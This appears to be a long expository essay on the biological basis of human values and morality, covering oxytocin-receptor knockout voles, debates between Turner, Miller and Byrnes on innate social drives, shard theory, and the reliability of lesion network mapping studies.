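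The variants associated with trust also tend to be associated with lower neuroticism and fewer symptoms of depression, so they may affect temperament in general more than trust in particular. Earlier researchers had tested a few genes they suspected of influencing trust, with inconsistent results. They often tested the gene for the oxytocin receptor, the protein through which the hormone oxytocin mainly acts on cells. When Burgos Sequeros and colleagues pooled their variants by gene, no gene reached statistical significance.

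### The prairie vole's bond

Oxytocin owes much of its reputation as a "social hormone" to the prairie vole, a small North American rodent. Researchers trapping wild prairie voles caught mates together more often than chance, while they caught meadow voles, a closely related species, alone. In the laboratory, bonded prairie voles huddle with their partners and attack strangers of the opposite sex. Prairie voles also have more oxytocin receptors in certain brain regions than their less monogamous relatives. Giving them oxytocin made them bond, and drugs that block the receptor prevented bonding, so it was reasonable to conclude that voles need the receptor to bond.

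Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to create three lines of voles without the receptor, each with a different disabling mutation in the receptor gene. A radioactive compound that normally binds to the receptor did not bind in any of the three lines. The researchers housed each mutant with a normal vole of the opposite sex for a week, then let the mutant choose between that partner and a stranger.

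Males and females of all three mutant lines preferred their partners about as strongly as normal voles did. They also attacked strangers, although males of one line were not clearly more aggressive to strangers than to their partners. Mutant parents cared for their pups normally. Mice without the receptor release no milk and lose all their pups, but mutant vole mothers raised some of theirs. Fewer of their pups survived than those of normal voles, and the survivors were lighter. The receptor seems to matter more for nursing than for bonding.

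Berendzen and colleagues offer several explanations for the conflict with the drug studies:

- Voles that grow up without the receptor may compensate by using other pathways. The researchers found no increase in oxytocin or in the related hormone vasopressin, but they could have missed subtler changes.
- The drugs may have blocked something else as well. This can't easily explain why earlier experimenters got similar results when they used viruses to change how much receptor certain brain regions made.
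- The system may have a spare. Oxytocin also acts on a vasopressin receptor, which could be enough to produce a bond.

Larry Young, who did some of the early vole work, favours compensation as the explanation. In The Transmitter's *‘Mind-blowing’ study upends conventional wisdom on oxytocin*, he said that an orchestra used to a conductor may struggle without one, but a street band that never had one gets along fine. On this view, the drugs blocked oxytocin signalling in brains that had developed with it, while the gene-edited voles developed without it. Nirao Shah, one of the leaders of the new study, replied that orchestras originally had no conductors and that oxytocin may be one player among several.

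A knockout is an animal bred without a working copy of a particular gene, and it shows whether a capacity can develop without that gene. These voles show that bonding doesn't require the oxytocin receptor. But the receptor may still contribute to the bond in ordinary voles, just as each kidney does real work although a person can live with one. If the voles had failed to bond, that would have shown that bonding requires the receptor, but not that the bond is located there. Removing the receptor from chosen brain regions in adult voles, as Berendzen and colleagues suggest, would come closer to settling its role, because adults that developed with the receptor have less chance to compensate for its loss.

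### Why the genome may not reach a concept

The vole studies concern one receptor. Alex Turner, whose case for studying human values came up earlier, offered a more general argument in 2022 about what genes can't do. It has four premises:

1. People learn concepts such as death, cheating or a friend's welfare from experience.
2. The neurons that come to carry a concept differ from person to person, so genes can't specify in advance which ones they will be.
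3. To make people fear death directly, the genome would have to build a circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about death, and connect it to fear.
4. Such a circuit would need either to know the concept's location in advance or to find the concept wherever it had formed, and evolution is unlikely to have produced a circuit that can search in this way.

Turner concludes that the genome can't directly attach values to most learned concepts. Turner took the idea from AI, where engineers can't write a program before training that will later read how many trees the trained system believes there are. Genes can still influence values indirectly, because they help to build the whole brain. They can also wire up the senses, since the nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places, so a detector for cute faces could trigger a reward from birth. That leaves innate drives as the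 most likely way for the genome to influence values.

In support of the second premise, Turner notes that people blind from birth develop very differently organised brains. A circuit aimed at the usual location of the concept "person" would miss it in their brains, yet they also care about others. The fourth premise is weaker. Turner's informed guess at the chance that evolution had managed such a circuit was first under 4%, then about 8% after talking to a colleague, and later 3%.

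Critics answer that evolution has produced ways around the problem. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing nearby, normally its mother, and so learns to recognise her. This crude detector only has to work long enough to train a better one, and it sometimes fails, as when a chick attaches itself to a person. Turner accepts the example but points out that the detector responds to something the chick sees and doesn't have to locate a concept. Other critics argue that brains evolved in bodies that already regulated hunger and fear. Because the newer parts of the brain learn to predict those bodily signals, just thinking about an armed stranger can set off fear. Turner concedes that the original argument should have discussed this older machinery, but still doubts that it gives the genome access to abstract ideas.

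### Miller's objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller rejected the argument in a 2022 critique of the theory of values that Turner and Pope had built on it. He called the theory close to a "blank slate" view of the mind. Miller argues that evolution doesn't require locating anything in the brain, because genetic variants build slightly different animals and the variants that work better spread. If genes couldn't specify complicated finished structures, he says, nobody would have a spine or a heart.

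Miller's main evidence is heritability, which averaged 49% across 17,804 traits in a meta-analysis of twin studies. Political values are about 40% heritable, and researchers have also found genetic influence on religiosity, moral intuitions, vegetarianism and voter turnout. Shared family surroundings usually explain much less of the variation. Heritability also tends to rise between childhood and adulthood, whereas he thinks it should fall if genes only set up a few simple rewards before experience takes over.

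This evidence shows that genetic differences affect values, but it doesn't refute Turner. Elections, for example, are far too recent for evolution to have built a circuit that detects thoughts about voting. If voter turnout is heritable anyway, genes must influence it indirectly, perhaps through temperament or through how rewarding people find company and approval. The same could be true of altruism. Rising heritability is also consistent with indirect influence, since someone with an inborn taste for order may need years to find politics that suit it. Pope replied to Miller that he expected genes to explain about half of the variation in values, and that the theory concerns how they do it.

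Miller's comparison with hearts weakens Turner's argument less than it seems to. A heart grows through chemical signals between cells in roughly the same positions in every embryo, while the place where a concept forms depends on the person's experience. But Miller is right that a mechanism can evolve without anyone being able to say in advance how it would work, and Turner has shown only that this one would be hard to build.

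Better evidence against Turner would be a value tied to an abstract idea that appeared in people with very different upbringings and that they could not have learned from any sight, sound or bodily feeling. If everyone held that value equally strongly, its heritability would be zero.

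## Innate social drives and learned values

Even if Turner is right that the genome can't locate a learned concept such as a friend's welfare, genes can still build circuits that produce reward, and these can shape what people learn to value from experience. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has developed this idea in detail, thinks that a small set of circuits deep in the brain produces compassion, the wish for approval and much of people's respect for norms. If he is right, nearly everyone is born with the same small core of human alignment, but its effects depend heavily on the company they keep.

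### How fixed circuits could respond to learned ideas

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random settings and builds a model of the world from experience. Genes specify the circuits of the steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Among other things, this subsystem produces the reward signals that make eating good when a person is hungry and make pain bad. The learning subsystem comes to favour thoughts and actions that preceded a reward.

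Byrnes faces much the same difficulty as Turner in explaining how learned patterns connect to innate reactions, and calls it a "symbol grounding problem". For example, someone told that Xiu finds them cute may react quite differently than if they were told the same about Fang, although the two remarks sound much alike and reach the brain by the same route.

The problem is this hard only if the cortex starts without concepts. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people are born with some knowledge. If that knowledge included a concept of other people's feelings, at a predictable place in the brain, genes could connect it directly to reward. Byrnes is reluctant to accept this because he has other reasons to think the cortex learns from scratch.

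He begins with an easier case, the fear of spiders. A visual area in the brainstem probably contains a crude spider detector, which also responds to centipedes and misses a venomous spider that sits still. But people also flinch when somebody tells them there is a spider behind them. To explain this, Byrnes proposes a "short-term predictor", a group of cells that learns to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. It receives activity from the cortex, makes a prediction and adjusts its connections according to the error:

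error = actual reaction − predicted reaction

After a few encounters with spiders, the word "spider" is enough to activate the predictor, whose output can itself set off the alarm, so the brainstem doesn't need a concept of a spider.

Other people's feelings are harder, because no detector can observe them. Byrnes's solution is to train a predictor on a person's own feelings and then use it on somebody else's. In the version of May 2026, it works roughly as follows:

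1. The cortex forms concepts of bodily feelings, such as pleasure. A predictor learns which concept goes with actual pleasure signals in the steering subsystem. It learns only while the person is attending to their own feelings.
2. The cortex also learns that pleasure goes with smiling, for instance because people notice themselves smile when they are pleased.
3. Zoe walks in. Innate detectors respond to her face or voice and trigger a "social attention reflex", which for a fraction of a second draws attention to Zoe and away from the person's own body.
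4. The concept of pleasure is now free to respond to Zoe. Her smile activates it, and it activates the predictor. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes the predictor's output on, so the steering subsystem gets a signal of how Zoe seems to feel.

The restriction on learning in step 1 is essential. Zoe often smiles when the person watching her feels nothing in particular. If the predictor kept learning at those moments, it would gradually stop responding to the thought of pleasure.

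In Byrnes's theory, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. If someone imagines Zoe looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem can't use that information because it has no circuits for saxophones. Byrnes prefers this theory to the simpler idea that people evolved direct reactions to particular facial expressions, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

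One reader objected that such predictors would learn far too much, since people don't become afraid of exercise bikes after a spider lands on one. Byrnes accepts that they do, but too slightly to notice, because one incident makes the bike only very weak evidence of danger. Spiders on five bikes in five different places would make the effect obvious. His reply is coherent, but it relies on an effect too small to feel after a single incident.

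### From another person's feelings to a motive

A signal that Zoe is pleased doesn't yet make anyone want to please her. Byrnes adds two quantities. One is a setting that is positive for friends and negative for enemies. The other is arousal, a brief jump in alertness that tracks how much is at stake in dealing with the person. Simplified, the proposal is that

reward = friend–enemy setting × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

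Suppose a neighbour is a friend (+1), causes mild arousal (0.5) and looks miserable (−4). Multiplying these gives a reward of −2, so seeing the neighbour's misery is unpleasant. A boss who is just as friendly and miserable but causes twice the arousal produces −4. If the neighbour becomes an enemy (−1), the same misery produces +2 and is enjoyable. Byrnes doesn't think the real relation is pure multiplication, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

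In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) sorts the rewards from this one circuit into four kinds, based on how a person sees someone else and whether that someone is thinking about them at the time.

| | The other is thinking of something else | The other is thinking about the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval reward: wanting friends to think well of one |
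| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

Approval reward needs no extra mechanism. The circuit is most active when another person makes eye contact or says hello, and that person is usually thinking about whoever they are greeting. People therefore learn to want others to feel good about them in particular.

### Sympathy and looking away

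Sympathy reward makes people want to relieve a friend's suffering, and Byrnes thinks it is also a large part of why general moral principles against suffering seem appealing. But thinking about the suffering is unpleasant, and people can stop the unpleasantness without helping. It is often easier to think about something else, or they can persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine, doesn't matter or deserves it.

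People can also avoid feeling sympathy by dehumanizing others. If someone sees a beggar's deformities rather than his face, or thinks of a slave as a kind of machine, the social attention reflex may not occur, and without it there is no sympathy. Byrnes argues that people have a motive to see others this way because it makes them feel better. He finds it more puzzling that anyone ever attends to a suffering friend. He thinks people do so partly because anxiety holds their attention and partly because they enjoy imagining how compassionate they look.

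Sympathy can also do harm when it works, by leading people to help one person at another's expense or to relieve distress today in a way that makes things worse later. Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would push people to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, and that approval reward usually stops them.

The circuit therefore favours friends over people in general. A soldier with a normal circuit could be willing to die for her squad and still shell a village the same day. Whether the circuit leads her to spare the villagers depends on whether she sees them as people, and as friends or enemies.

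### Approval and status

Byrnes attributes three main effects to approval reward. People seek credit and avoid blame, they want others to admire them, and they follow the norms of those they look up to. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because they care more about the older teenagers' opinions.

Approval reward can work without an audience, since people can imagine one. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did so 10,000 times a day, each time getting a faint version of the reward from real praise, which we sometimes call pride. Knowing that nobody will find out doesn't immediately cancel the effect, just as sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside isn't relaxing even if you know the spider can't escape. This makes internalised values harder to identify, because guaranteeing anonymity in an experiment such as a dictator game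 doesn't remove the imagined observers.

The same drive leads people to flatter, sugar-coat bad news, lie about mistakes and compete for credit. Powerful people surround themselves with yes-men because agreement is pleasant, and subordinates play along because an important person's approval is especially rewarding. Groups can also come to compete for status over nearly anything, since people may value an activity mainly because others do.

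These rewards may be weak in some people. Byrnes suspects that low arousal is the root cause of sociopathy, at least in its stereotypical form. In the formula above, low arousal shrinks every social reward but doesn't weaken hunger. He uses this to explain an observation by the psychologist Martha Stout, who regards appeals to pity as a telltale sign of a sociopath. Asking for pity is an effective way to get things from people, and someone who doesn't care how others see them has no reason to avoid it.

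Compassion and the wish for approval don't always go together. In Byrnes's account, someone who barely reacts to people across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will learn to want admiration more than others' happiness. He suggests that many autistic people show the reverse pattern because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. One reader reported almost no guilt or concern for others but a strong need to be liked. Byrnes suggested that the reader might feel guilt without noticing it, or might have learned to shut out painful sympathy, and he acknowledged that the case went beyond what he understood. A theory that can accommodate so many combinations is difficult to test by observing behavior.

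### Values as habits and values as words

Turner and Pope's shard theory also starts from reward, but doesn't need such specialised social circuits. It describes values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives an example. When a friend's smile activates a person's reward system, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke or to meet the friend. After many such events, the person has a "friendship" shard that influences what they do when a friend is involved.

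Byrnes agrees that people learn what they want in roughly this way. He adds that a learned desire persists only if it keeps predicting reward, so a lasting concern for others needs a lasting source of reward. The social circuits he proposes are meant to be that source. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, instead criticizes shard theory for leaving out top-down influences on what people come to value, while granting that its emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning.

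Beren Millidge regards values as mainly linguistic concepts. Millidge argues that innate rewards are strong when people are hungry or in danger but give little guidance once basic needs are met. People then ask what they *should* do, and they answer using a model of the world learned largely from other people's talk. In this account, the prefrontal cortex can make plans to fit a concept such as honesty without any new reward. It can also send signals to the reward system, so that acting honestly becomes rewarding in itself.

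Millidge thinks concepts acquire value by association. If people constantly hear about a new political cause alongside one they already support, they tend to start supporting the new one, even if the two are logically unrelated. Propagandists exploit this. Habits of thought can also outlast the beliefs that produced them, which helps explain why people act against values they profess.

Imagine a town that gradually stops admiring generosity and starts admiring toughness, while everyone's innate reward circuits stay the same. The three accounts make different predictions:

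- On Byrnes's account, people would want approval as much as before and would now seek it by being tough. A friend's pain would still bother them, so they would have to hide their sympathy or learn to look away.
- On shard theory, values would change as far as people's experiences of reward changed. Children whose toughness brought smiles would grow up valuing it, while their grandparents would stay generous in the situations where they had learned to be. Speeches would have little effect unless they changed what led to reward.
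- On Millidge's account, the talk alone could change people's values, even those of adults, although old habits would lag behind. The new ideal would start to collapse if following it left people hungry or unsafe.

These would be hard to tell apart in a real town, because praise is both talk and a reward. Someone who becomes tougher after hearing toughness praised might have absorbed a concept or might want to be praised next. A better test would be an adult who changes their values after reading a book alone, even though everyone they know disagrees. That seems to favour Millidge, but Byrnes could reply that the reader imagines the author's approval.

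In Byrnes's account, the innate circuits are essential, but differences between towns would come mostly from local culture.

### How punishment could get started

A reader of Byrnes's work on approval reward accepted that it explains why people follow norms but doubted that it explains why they enforce them. In a group that approves of honesty, being honest earns approval, but punishing a liar earns it only if onlookers take the punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. They will do that only if they have seen people punish what they dislike. If nobody in the group had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect approval for it, so approval reward could keep enforcement going but couldn't start it. The reader added that sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing tasteless clothes.

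Byrnes called this good pushback and proposed a two-step answer. The first step involves no norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain starts to treat Beth somewhat less as a friend and more as an enemy. Alice gets angry, starts to enjoy Beth's discomfort, and so naturally punishes her.

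In the second step, everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at those they think behave badly. Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty. When Ella lies, Carol can get angry at her to show Doris that Carol values honesty too. Carol expects Doris to draw that conclusion and finds the expectation rewarding. The same reasoning works if Doris cares about baggy jeans, which addresses the reader's point about clothes.

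This answers the objection if ordinary frustration turns friends into enemies, at least briefly. Byrnes says he hasn't worked out how that happens, and the reader found the answer plausible on condition that he does. Even then, it explains only why people punish, since the circuits would support punishing people for wearing skinny jeans as well as they would support punishing them for lying. The circuits also wouldn't enforce a norm until people had learned from one another what anger means, so enforcement depends on a shared history as well as on individual brains.

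### What neuroscientists have established

Researchers have good evidence for some of the foundations. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that many social interactions are rewarding and that animals will work for access to them. Scientists at a 2022 conference reported a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus that signal whether an animal has company or is isolated (Medical Xpress, 2022). Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, by a researcher with similar views, describes later work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead mice to seek more contact when reunited.

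The article also supports the idea that reward can depend on something learned. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that even a small brain can use many separate teaching signals.

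None of this shows that mice or people have the circuit that Byrnes describes. Asterisk calls his theory "far from validated in its details". Rats will free a trapped companion, but only one they are friendly with, which looks like an effect of the friend–enemy setting. Byrnes notes that there could be a simpler explanation, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding. According to the National Academies, the neural bases of empathy and compassion are still unclear, and both engage a broad network of brain regions. A small circuit could still drive such a network, but this finding is not evidence that one does. *Central questions for social neuroscience research* (2026), by the editors of a special collection in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, says that the field was only beginning to answer questions such as how far social states are innate or learned.

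Byrnes is most confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the method for reading other people's feelings, although he rewrote that part in May 2026 to remove errors and muddled thinking. He calls the compassion circuit much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons for the friend–enemy setting, and he can only guess where the social attention reflex is.

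To find the reflex, he suggests that researchers identify the cells that detect faces, trace the cells they signal to, and study those one by one. If researchers find the cells that produce the reflex, they could silence them in an animal and see whether it stops responding to its companions' distress but still eats when hungry.

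## Whether morality has a place in the brain

Neuroscientists began scanning people during moral judgement around 2000, and many expected to find brain regions dedicated to morality. Young and Dungan (2012) reviewed the search in *Where in the brain is morality?* and answered "everywhere and maybe nowhere". Moral judgement draws on abilities spread over much of the brain, and researchers had found no region that serves it alone.

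### The search for a moral region

The early experiments compared moral material with similar material that wasn't moral. People in a scanner read "We break the law when necessary" and "Stones are made of water", or looked at pictures of assaults and of dangerous animals. A region that responded more strongly to the moral items would be a candidate for specifically moral thought, provided the two sets differed in no other way. Researchers tried to match the sets for emotional force and the number of people in them. Even so, most of the regions that responded more strongly to the moral items were already associated with emotion or with working out what other people think.

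Two of these regions matter most here. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps produce emotional reactions to what a person sees or thinks about. The right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear, responds when people consider someone's beliefs and intentions.

Attempted murder shows how the two contribute. If a man shoots at his neighbour and misses, nobody is hurt, so an onlooker who condemns him must work out what he intended and also react to it. When Young and colleagues briefly disrupted the right temporoparietal junction with magnetic pulses, participants became more lenient about attempted harms. Patients with ventromedial damage are also lenient about attempted harms, and even judge them less harshly than accidents that hurt somebody. Young and Dungan think these patients understand the intention but have no emotional reaction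 to it. Disrupting either step produces a similar error, as we would expect if the judgement depends on both.

Neither step is specifically moral. People also need to infer others' beliefs to predict, for example, that a friend will look for her keys in the wrong drawer. Young and Dungan argue that a truly moral brain region would have to handle all moral judgements, including those about fairness, loyalty and purity as well as harm, and nothing else. Unlike researchers who study face recognition, who have a candidate region even if they dispute it, those who study morality had no candidate.

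Some theorists propose a "moral faculty" that combines ordinary ingredients by a rule such as "intent + cause + harm = wrong". Young and Dungan answer that combining them doesn't require a special faculty. People judge the volume of a glass from its height and width, and nobody infers that the brain has a volume faculty. They allow that the idea of harm could itself be specifically moral and inborn, since even infants seem to disapprove of those who hurt others.

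"Everywhere" is an awkward answer, though. If the "moral brain" covers every ability that moral judgement uses, then it includes memory, attention and planning, and could end up being the whole brain. But the argument only rules out a region used solely for moral judgement. Bob's judgement of size was part of dividing the cake fairly, even though he also uses it to pack his school bag. In the same way, a general-purpose region can be part of moral judgement.

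Brain scans are poor evidence of what each region contributes, because a region can be active during a judgement without affecting it. Brain damage is better evidence, because researchers can look for what changed after a region was damaged.

### Generosity after damage to the amygdala

Urbach-Wiethe disease is an inherited disorder with fewer than 150 known cases, an unusually large number of them in Namaqualand, in northern South Africa. It can destroy the basolateral amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, while sparing the rest of the brain. Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues asked five people with this damage and 16 without it to play dictator games with recipients ranging from close friends to strangers. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *How does our brain regulate generosity?*, the patients were as generous as the others to people they were close to,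 but notably more selfish towards everyone else.

Researchers describe such behaviour with a discounting curve. Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Social discounting of pain*, define a social discount rate, which is how quickly the value of rewarding someone falls as social distance increases. To measure distance, experimenters ask people to imagine a list that runs from their closest friend or relative, at number 1, to a distant acquaintance at number 100. A common form of the curve is

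value to the giver = *A* / (1 + *kN*)

where *A* is the amount the other person would receive, *N* is that person's place on the list and *k* is the discount rate. *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network* uses a choice between $40 for oneself and $55 for person 25. Someone who finds the two equally attractive has a *k* of 0.015, because 55 / (1 + 0.015 × 25) = 40.

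If *k* rises to 0.05, the value of giving $55 to the closest friend falls only from about $54 to $52, but for person 50 it halves, from about $31 to $16. Changing this one number produces roughly the pattern that Kalenscher and colleagues found. The patients were still generous to their friends after the basolateral amygdala was destroyed, which we wouldn't expect if generosity depended on it. The researchers conclude that it adjusts how generous people are at each social distance, but that altruism itself doesn't require it.

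The study had only five patients, and because their disease is inherited, they may have had years to adapt to the damage. They also find it hard to recognise emotion in faces. Perhaps they give less to people they barely know because they feel less for them, in which case the amygdala contributes before any decision about money. This explanation would fit the curve equally well. The result also doesn't test Byrnes's innate social drives, since he puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem and the drives in the steering subsystem.

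### Prefrontal damage in adults and in infants

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also changes how people treat others, and in adults it affects this more than how they pursue their own interests. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* compared adults with this damage to healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Participants chose whether to make an effort for a reward that went either to them or to another person. Effort deterred the ventromedial patients no more than it deterred those with other damage when the reward was their own, but when the reward was for someone else, effort reduced its value to them about twice as steeply.

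All three groups were less willing to work for another person than for themselves. The damage therefore strengthened a bias that healthy people already have. The region seems necessary for the usual amount of prosocial motivation, but the patients still had some.

Their moral judgements change as well. In two independent studies that Young and Dungan describe, patients were more likely than healthy people to approve of pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. The patients' general intelligence was largely intact, so Young and Dungan attribute the difference to blunted emotion. Many utilitarians would also push the man, so the patients' approval does not show a loss of morality.

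Prefrontal damage seems to do more harm early in life than in adulthood. In 1999 the neuropsychologist Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up stealing and lying, with little sign of remorse, and both did badly on tests of moral reasoning. People injured as adults usually pass these tests, even when they make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

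If this part of the brain stored people's morality, losing it at 40 should be at least as bad as losing it at one, especially since infants' brains are generally better at compensating for damage. More likely, the region helps children learn from the emotional consequences of what they do, and adults who lose it can still use some of what they learned. This fits the idea that people acquire many of their values through reward and experience. But two cases can't establish it, and a brain injury in infancy can also change how family and teachers treat the child.

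### Seventeen lesions and one network

Brain damage occasionally comes before a first crime. In 17 such people, the lesions were in different places, which seems to rule out a single region as the explanation. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, asked whether the damaged places all belonged to the same network. They used lesion network mapping, which works roughly as follows:

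1. Trace each patient's lesion onto a standard map of the brain.
2. Take brain scans of many healthy people at rest, often 1,000 of them. Measure how closely activity at the site of the lesion rises and falls with activity everywhere else, and average the results. The places with strong correlations are those to which the damaged site is normally connected.
3. Combine the patients' maps and look for places to which most or all of the lesions are connected.

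Step 2 uses connections measured in healthy people because researchers rarely have scans of patients from before the injury.

All 17 lesions mapped to one brain network, which included regions involved in moral decisions, valuing options and understanding other minds, but not those involved in empathy or self-control. Another 23 cases, in which it was less certain that the damage came before the crimes, gave similar results. On this evidence, morality could be located in a network of brain regions.

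Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) reported the researchers' warning that not everyone with damage in the network will commit crimes, and that genes and social surroundings probably matter too. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that doctors tend to write up a case only when they see a link between the lesion and the behaviour. Patients with the same damage who did not commit crimes would be missing from the literature.

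*Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later study that singled out the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres between the front of the temporal lobe and the lower frontal lobe. Damage to it was more common in people who began committing crimes after a brain lesion, especially in those who were violent.

Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury*, collected 61 published cases of people who became aggressive or irritable after brain damage. The lesions fell into two groups, with 14 connected mainly to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in motivation and control, and 47 to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The second group's network looked much like the one for crime, but 29 of the 61 patients had also been in the crime study, so some resemblance was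 to be expected.

In the case descriptions, the two groups' behaviour differed only in the rate of crime, which was higher in the second group (25 of 47 patients, against 5 of 14 in the first). The first group's network most resembled that of lesions that cause akinetic mutism, a condition in which people stop initiating movement and speech although they aren't paralysed. Miller and colleagues suggest that the two conditions disturb motivation in different ways. Another possible explanation is that the method gives similar maps for dissimilar conditions.

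### The same map for every condition

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that it usually does. They noticed that published maps for migraine, addiction, stuttering and many other conditions looked alike, and traced the likeness to the arithmetic. Let C(*a*, *b*) be the correlation between regions *a* and *b* in the healthy volunteers. If each patient *s* has damage in one region, *m<sub>s</sub>*, then the value of the final map at region *r* is in essence

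map(*r*) = Σ<sub>s</sub> C(*m<sub>s</sub>*, *r*)

Each lesion corresponds to one row of the same table of correlations, and the method adds up those rows. If the lesions are scattered, the sum soon resembles the sum of all the rows in the table, which only shows how strongly each region is connected to the brain as a whole.

In a hypothetical brain with five regions, activity in a hub, H, correlates at 0.6 with activity in each of the other four (A, B, C and D), which correlate with one another at only 0.1. Each region's score is the sum of its correlations with the damaged regions. Patients with the first condition have lesions in A and B, so H scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, A and B score 1.1 each (counting each one's perfect correlation with itself), and C and D score 0.2 each. Patients with the second condition have lesions in C and D, so H again scores 1.2, while C and D score 1.1 each and A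 and B score 0.2 each. H scores highest for both conditions, although they share no lesion sites and no patient has damage in H.

Real brains have thousands of such rows, but the sum of a small sample is already close to the sum of them all. In simulations, maps made from 20 to 25 scattered lesions correlated at more than 0.62 with the sum of all the rows. Darby and colleagues had 17 lesions. When van den Heuvel and colleagues re-examined 102 published networks, each overlapped strongly with an average of 24 others. Shuffling the lesions around the brain often produced nearly the same map as the patients' real lesions.

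Such similarity might mean that many disorders affect the same hubs. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, thinks the shared pattern may be worth understanding. But van den Heuvel and colleagues also scrambled the connections between regions, keeping each region's number of connections the same. The maps for several conditions were still much alike. The researchers conclude that the procedure produces the convergence, which is therefore not evidence of a shared disease circuit.

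Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, replied that they already correct for this. Voyles Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that they rely on specificity tests, which check whether lesions that cause one condition have different connections from lesions that cause others. They reanalysed their data with statisticians' help and concluded that their maps were specific to each condition. Fox conceded that they had never published a clear guide to the whole procedure. Both aggression networks passed such a test against 716 lesions that had caused 22 other syndromes.

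Van den Heuvel and colleagues consider such tests weak. A large mixture of lesions from other disorders is close to a random scatter, so the comparison mostly shows that the patients' lesions aren't scattered at random. In their simulations, sets of lesions with only modest overlap usually passed the test. Lesions that merely tended to be in the same part of the brain would therefore usually pass, whether or not a network was involved in the symptom.

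Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and checked whether the real map showed more agreement than the random ones. The maps for amnesia, stuttering and visual deficits passed. No region passed for migraine, which had only 11 lesions, or for a mixed set of 100 lesions from different disorders. In a similar earlier test by Van den Heuvel and colleagues, 70 of 78 maps failed.

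The method can therefore find real networks, but a published map isn't good evidence of one until it has passed a test like this. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* includes such a test rather than relying on the similarity of maps alone. Cui and colleagues also recommend comparing a condition with closely related ones. Crime and aggression weren't among the ten conditions they studied, but a suitable comparison for crime would be people who became impulsive and tactless after brain damage but broke no laws. If their lesions gave the same map, the network would have more to do with self-restraint than with crime. The uncinate finding may be more reliable, since it concerns which fibres the lesions damaged.

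### What damage can establish

Even a reliable link between a lesion and a behaviour can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip from early home computers and game consoles that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, and disabled the transistors one at a time to see which games still started.

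Nearly half the transistors made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. Some stopped only one. Each of these takes part in a small operation, such as adding two digits, which one game happens to need at start-up and the others don't. The chip therefore has no Donkey Kong transistor, although by the usual logic any transistor that stops only Donkey Kong would be one. The games differ because their programs differ, and the programs aren't in the transistors' wiring.

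A brain region contains millions of cells, and brains tolerate the loss of single cells far better than this chip tolerates the loss of a transistor. Regions such as the visual cortex also specialise in ways that single transistors don't. Jonas and Kording's result shows that a part can be necessary for exactly one behaviour without having that behaviour as its function, but it doesn't show that lesion studies of brains are usually wrong.

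If a person's behavior changes soon after a brain injury, and people with similar injuries elsewhere in the brain don't change in the same way, the damaged part probably contributed to how the person behaved before. The ventromedial studies meet this standard better than the collections of criminal cases, because researchers chose the patients by where the damage was and then tested their behavior. But studying lesions is only one of the three experiments in the revised test of mutual manipulability, so researchers also need to stimulate the part and record from it while people help or harm one another.

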